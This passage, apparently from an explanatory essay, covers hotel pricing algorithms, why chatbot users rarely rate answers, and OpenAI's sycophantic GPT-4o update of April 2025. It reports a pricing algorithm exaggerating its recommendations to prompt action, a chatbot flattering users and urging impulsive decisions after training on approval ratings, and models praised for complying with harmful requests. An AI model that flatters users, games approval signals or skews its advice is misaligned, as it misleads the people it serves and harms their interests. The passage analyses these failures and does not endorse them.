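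Managers changed a price about once every 35 days, although the recommendation changed about every seven days. The daily chance of a price change was below 1% if the recommendation hadn't moved since the last price change, and above 11% if it had moved by more than 10%. When managers did change a price, they chose exactly the recommended price 84% of the time, and 95% of the time after a large move in the recommendation.

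Managers mostly did not act on the recommendations, and when they did, they mostly copied the recommended price. The evidence that they respond strategically comes from the prices they entered themselves, which moved in the same direction as the recommendation but by an average of only 0.72% for every 1% it had moved. Garcia and colleagues conclude that managers expect the algorithm to exaggerate.

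The company has a reason to exaggerate the price changes it recommends. Suppose a room is priced at €100 and the algorithm's information points to €110. The manager may not think the change is worth the trouble today. A recommendation of €112 makes the current price look further from the right one, so the manager is more likely to act. But a manager who copies it charges €2 too much, which lowers the hotel's profit and therefore hurts the company too. Garcia and colleagues estimated where these two effects balance and found that recommendations exaggerate the necessary change by a factor of about 1.2, as in this example. The algorithm exaggerates both price rises and price cuts, unlike a robot arm whose reward favours longer rests, which exaggerates in only one direction.

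Based on the 0.72 figure alone, the factor would be 1/0.72, or about 1.39. The estimate is lower because managers who expect exaggeration are more likely to type in a price when their own information points in the opposite direction from the recommendation. The prices they type in therefore follow the recommendation less closely than exaggeration alone would explain.

Garcia and colleagues never saw the algorithm and had no record of what the best price would have been. They inferred the exaggeration from a model in which managers know how much the algorithm exaggerates and the company can't gain by changing the amount. They got similar estimates when they dropped the second assumption. But managers who are cautious and habitually move prices less than anyone recommends could produce the same pattern even if the algorithm didn't exaggerate.

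The hotels gained slightly from the advice. The model implies that the arrangement reduced their losses from wrong prices by only about 1% to 2%, compared with never changing prices, and that there would have been almost no reduction without the recommendations. If the hotels had let the algorithm set prices, their losses would have fallen by 4% to 36%, depending on the hotel. The managers had more of the relevant information than the algorithm, but using it took too much effort. About 80% of the gain from letting the algorithm decide would have come from changing prices more often, and only 10% from ending the exaggeration.

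The receiver in Calvano and colleagues' model of price advice responds perfectly to every message. The hotel managers in Garcia and colleagues' records leave most messages unanswered, yet both sides still gain enough to continue. We can't tell from the records how often hotels give up on the advice, because Garcia and colleagues chose hotels with substantial experience of the system, which would exclude any that tried it and soon left.

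### Why users seldom rate a chatbot's answers

People who ask a chat assistant for help know whether the answer was useful and can tell the machine by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, but few do. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 software developers who used a coding assistant at Google. Over nine weeks, the developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Nam and colleagues attribute this to the developers' lack of motivation to interrupt their work.

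Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, counted signs of dissatisfaction in 40,000 conversations with a popular Chinese assistant.

| What the user did | Number of times |
|---|---|
| Repeated the request | 10,337 |
| Rephrased the request | 4,773 |
| Replied too soon to have read the answer | 756 |
| Complained | 199 |
| Dismissed the answer | 187 |
| Pressed the dislike button | 65 |

The benefit to the user explains this difference better than effort does, since pressing a button is easier than retyping a question. A rephrased question may bring a better answer within seconds, while Hong and colleagues point out that a rating contributes almost nothing to the task. If the rating improves the assistant at all, it does so later and mostly for other people. This fits Pilarski and colleagues' account, in which a sender weighs each signal by what the sender gets in return.

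Some people may never have started rating answers, or never noticed the button, so the counts don't show that people used to rate answers and then stopped. Hong and colleagues identified repeated requests by their similar wording and had a language model check them, but some users who repeated a request may just have wanted a second version.

Interviews give more direct evidence about motives, though from few people. Participants in *Feedback by Design* (2026) described giving up on correcting an assistant if it "gets basic things wrong more than twice", and abandoning a task within 15 to 20 minutes if it wasn't working. They also admitted giving vague instructions, such as "Improve the flow". A sender may therefore give up on a machine that could have helped if the signal had been clearer.

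Other users do search for better signals. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) found that people who rarely rate recommended content may still deliberately change their ordinary behaviour to influence what a platform shows them. Designers had treated such behaviour as evidence that users provide unintentionally. Once users know that the system learns from what they do, they can signal to it strategically.

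### What ordinary replies reveal

If users rarely press feedback buttons, a machine can try to learn from what they type. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled the user's messages in 109 conversations from two public collections. More than half of the messages in later turns contained feedback on the previous answer. Most of this feedback was negative, and it was often indirect, such as a request to label the axis of a chart.

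Nam and colleagues used a narrower test, looking for emotional tone. They used a language model to classify each message and found negative feeling in about 7% of turns and positive feeling in about 1%. The classifications matched human judgement in 75% of the cases the researchers checked. Satisfied people usually move on to the next task, so a machine that relied on praise would miss most of its successes.

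Praise can also be a poor training signal. Liu and colleagues found that people sometimes praised a model for going along with harmful requests that it should have refused. Training a model to repeat whatever earned praise would reinforce this compliance. Complaints contain more useful detail, but when Liu and colleagues used that detail to produce better answers and trained a model on them, the model improved on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

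A third option is to predict the ratings that users don't give. Hong and colleagues showed 26 language models 1,000 answers that users had liked and 1,000 they had disliked. All 26 were too optimistic about how users had reacted, and the most accurate overall recognised only 61.5% of the disliked answers. A model the researchers trained on about 17,000 real ratings recognised 72.4%. These predictions could give a machine far more feedback without extra effort from users, but they will share any faults in the ratings.

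Dissatisfied users may also stop using an assistant, but the evidence is weak. Developers whose messages were more negative in one four-week period were slightly less likely to use the Google assistant in the next, with a correlation of 0.15. Nam and colleagues warn that this doesn't establish cause. A developer with an unusually hard problem might be both more frustrated and more likely to try another tool. In a sample of 2,000 complaints to the Chinese assistant, more than 83% of conversations ended immediately after a poor reply. These users gave up on the conversation, but some may have returned to the assistant later.

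### The update that pleased users too much

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that its replies were aimed too much at pleasing users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

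OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

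Suppose someone with a poor business plan asks a model whether to leave their job and start the business. The model can give a frank answer or a flattering one. The table uses invented scores to show how the weight on approval can determine which one it gives.

| Answer | Main signal | Approval | Total with 20% weight on approval | Total with 50% weight on approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
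| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Training favours the frank answer at the lower weight and the flattering one at the higher weight, although the answers and people's ratings of them stay the same.

Ratings are somewhat informative, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people rate an answer when they read it, long before they find out whether the advice was good. A flattering answer pleases the user and raises the machine's reward, so the user has no reason to stop listening, the machine has no reason to stop flattering, and neither exit condition detects the problem. The judge who faced a persuasive prosecutor knew the odds and neither gained nor lost by listening, but this user may end up worse off and still believe that the machine helped.

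OpenAI's tests before the release had the same weakness. The company gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. Such a comparison can be good evidence that an update makes people like a model more, but it can't show that they are better off, because the measures only record what users like or choose to do. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but its release process had no specific test for sycophancy. The company trusted the users' response and released the update.

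How much the ratings contributed is less clear. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI said that each change "may have played a part". It said that user feedback in particular, which can favour more agreeable answers, had probably amplified the shift. But it didn't publish a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the ratings, so the claim that they contributed rests on the judgement of a company that had access to the evidence and was explaining its own mistake.

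OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when people come back to report that the advice failed. But if the person with the poor business plan leaves their job in April and runs out of money in September, they are unlikely to return to the old conversation and press thumbs-down.
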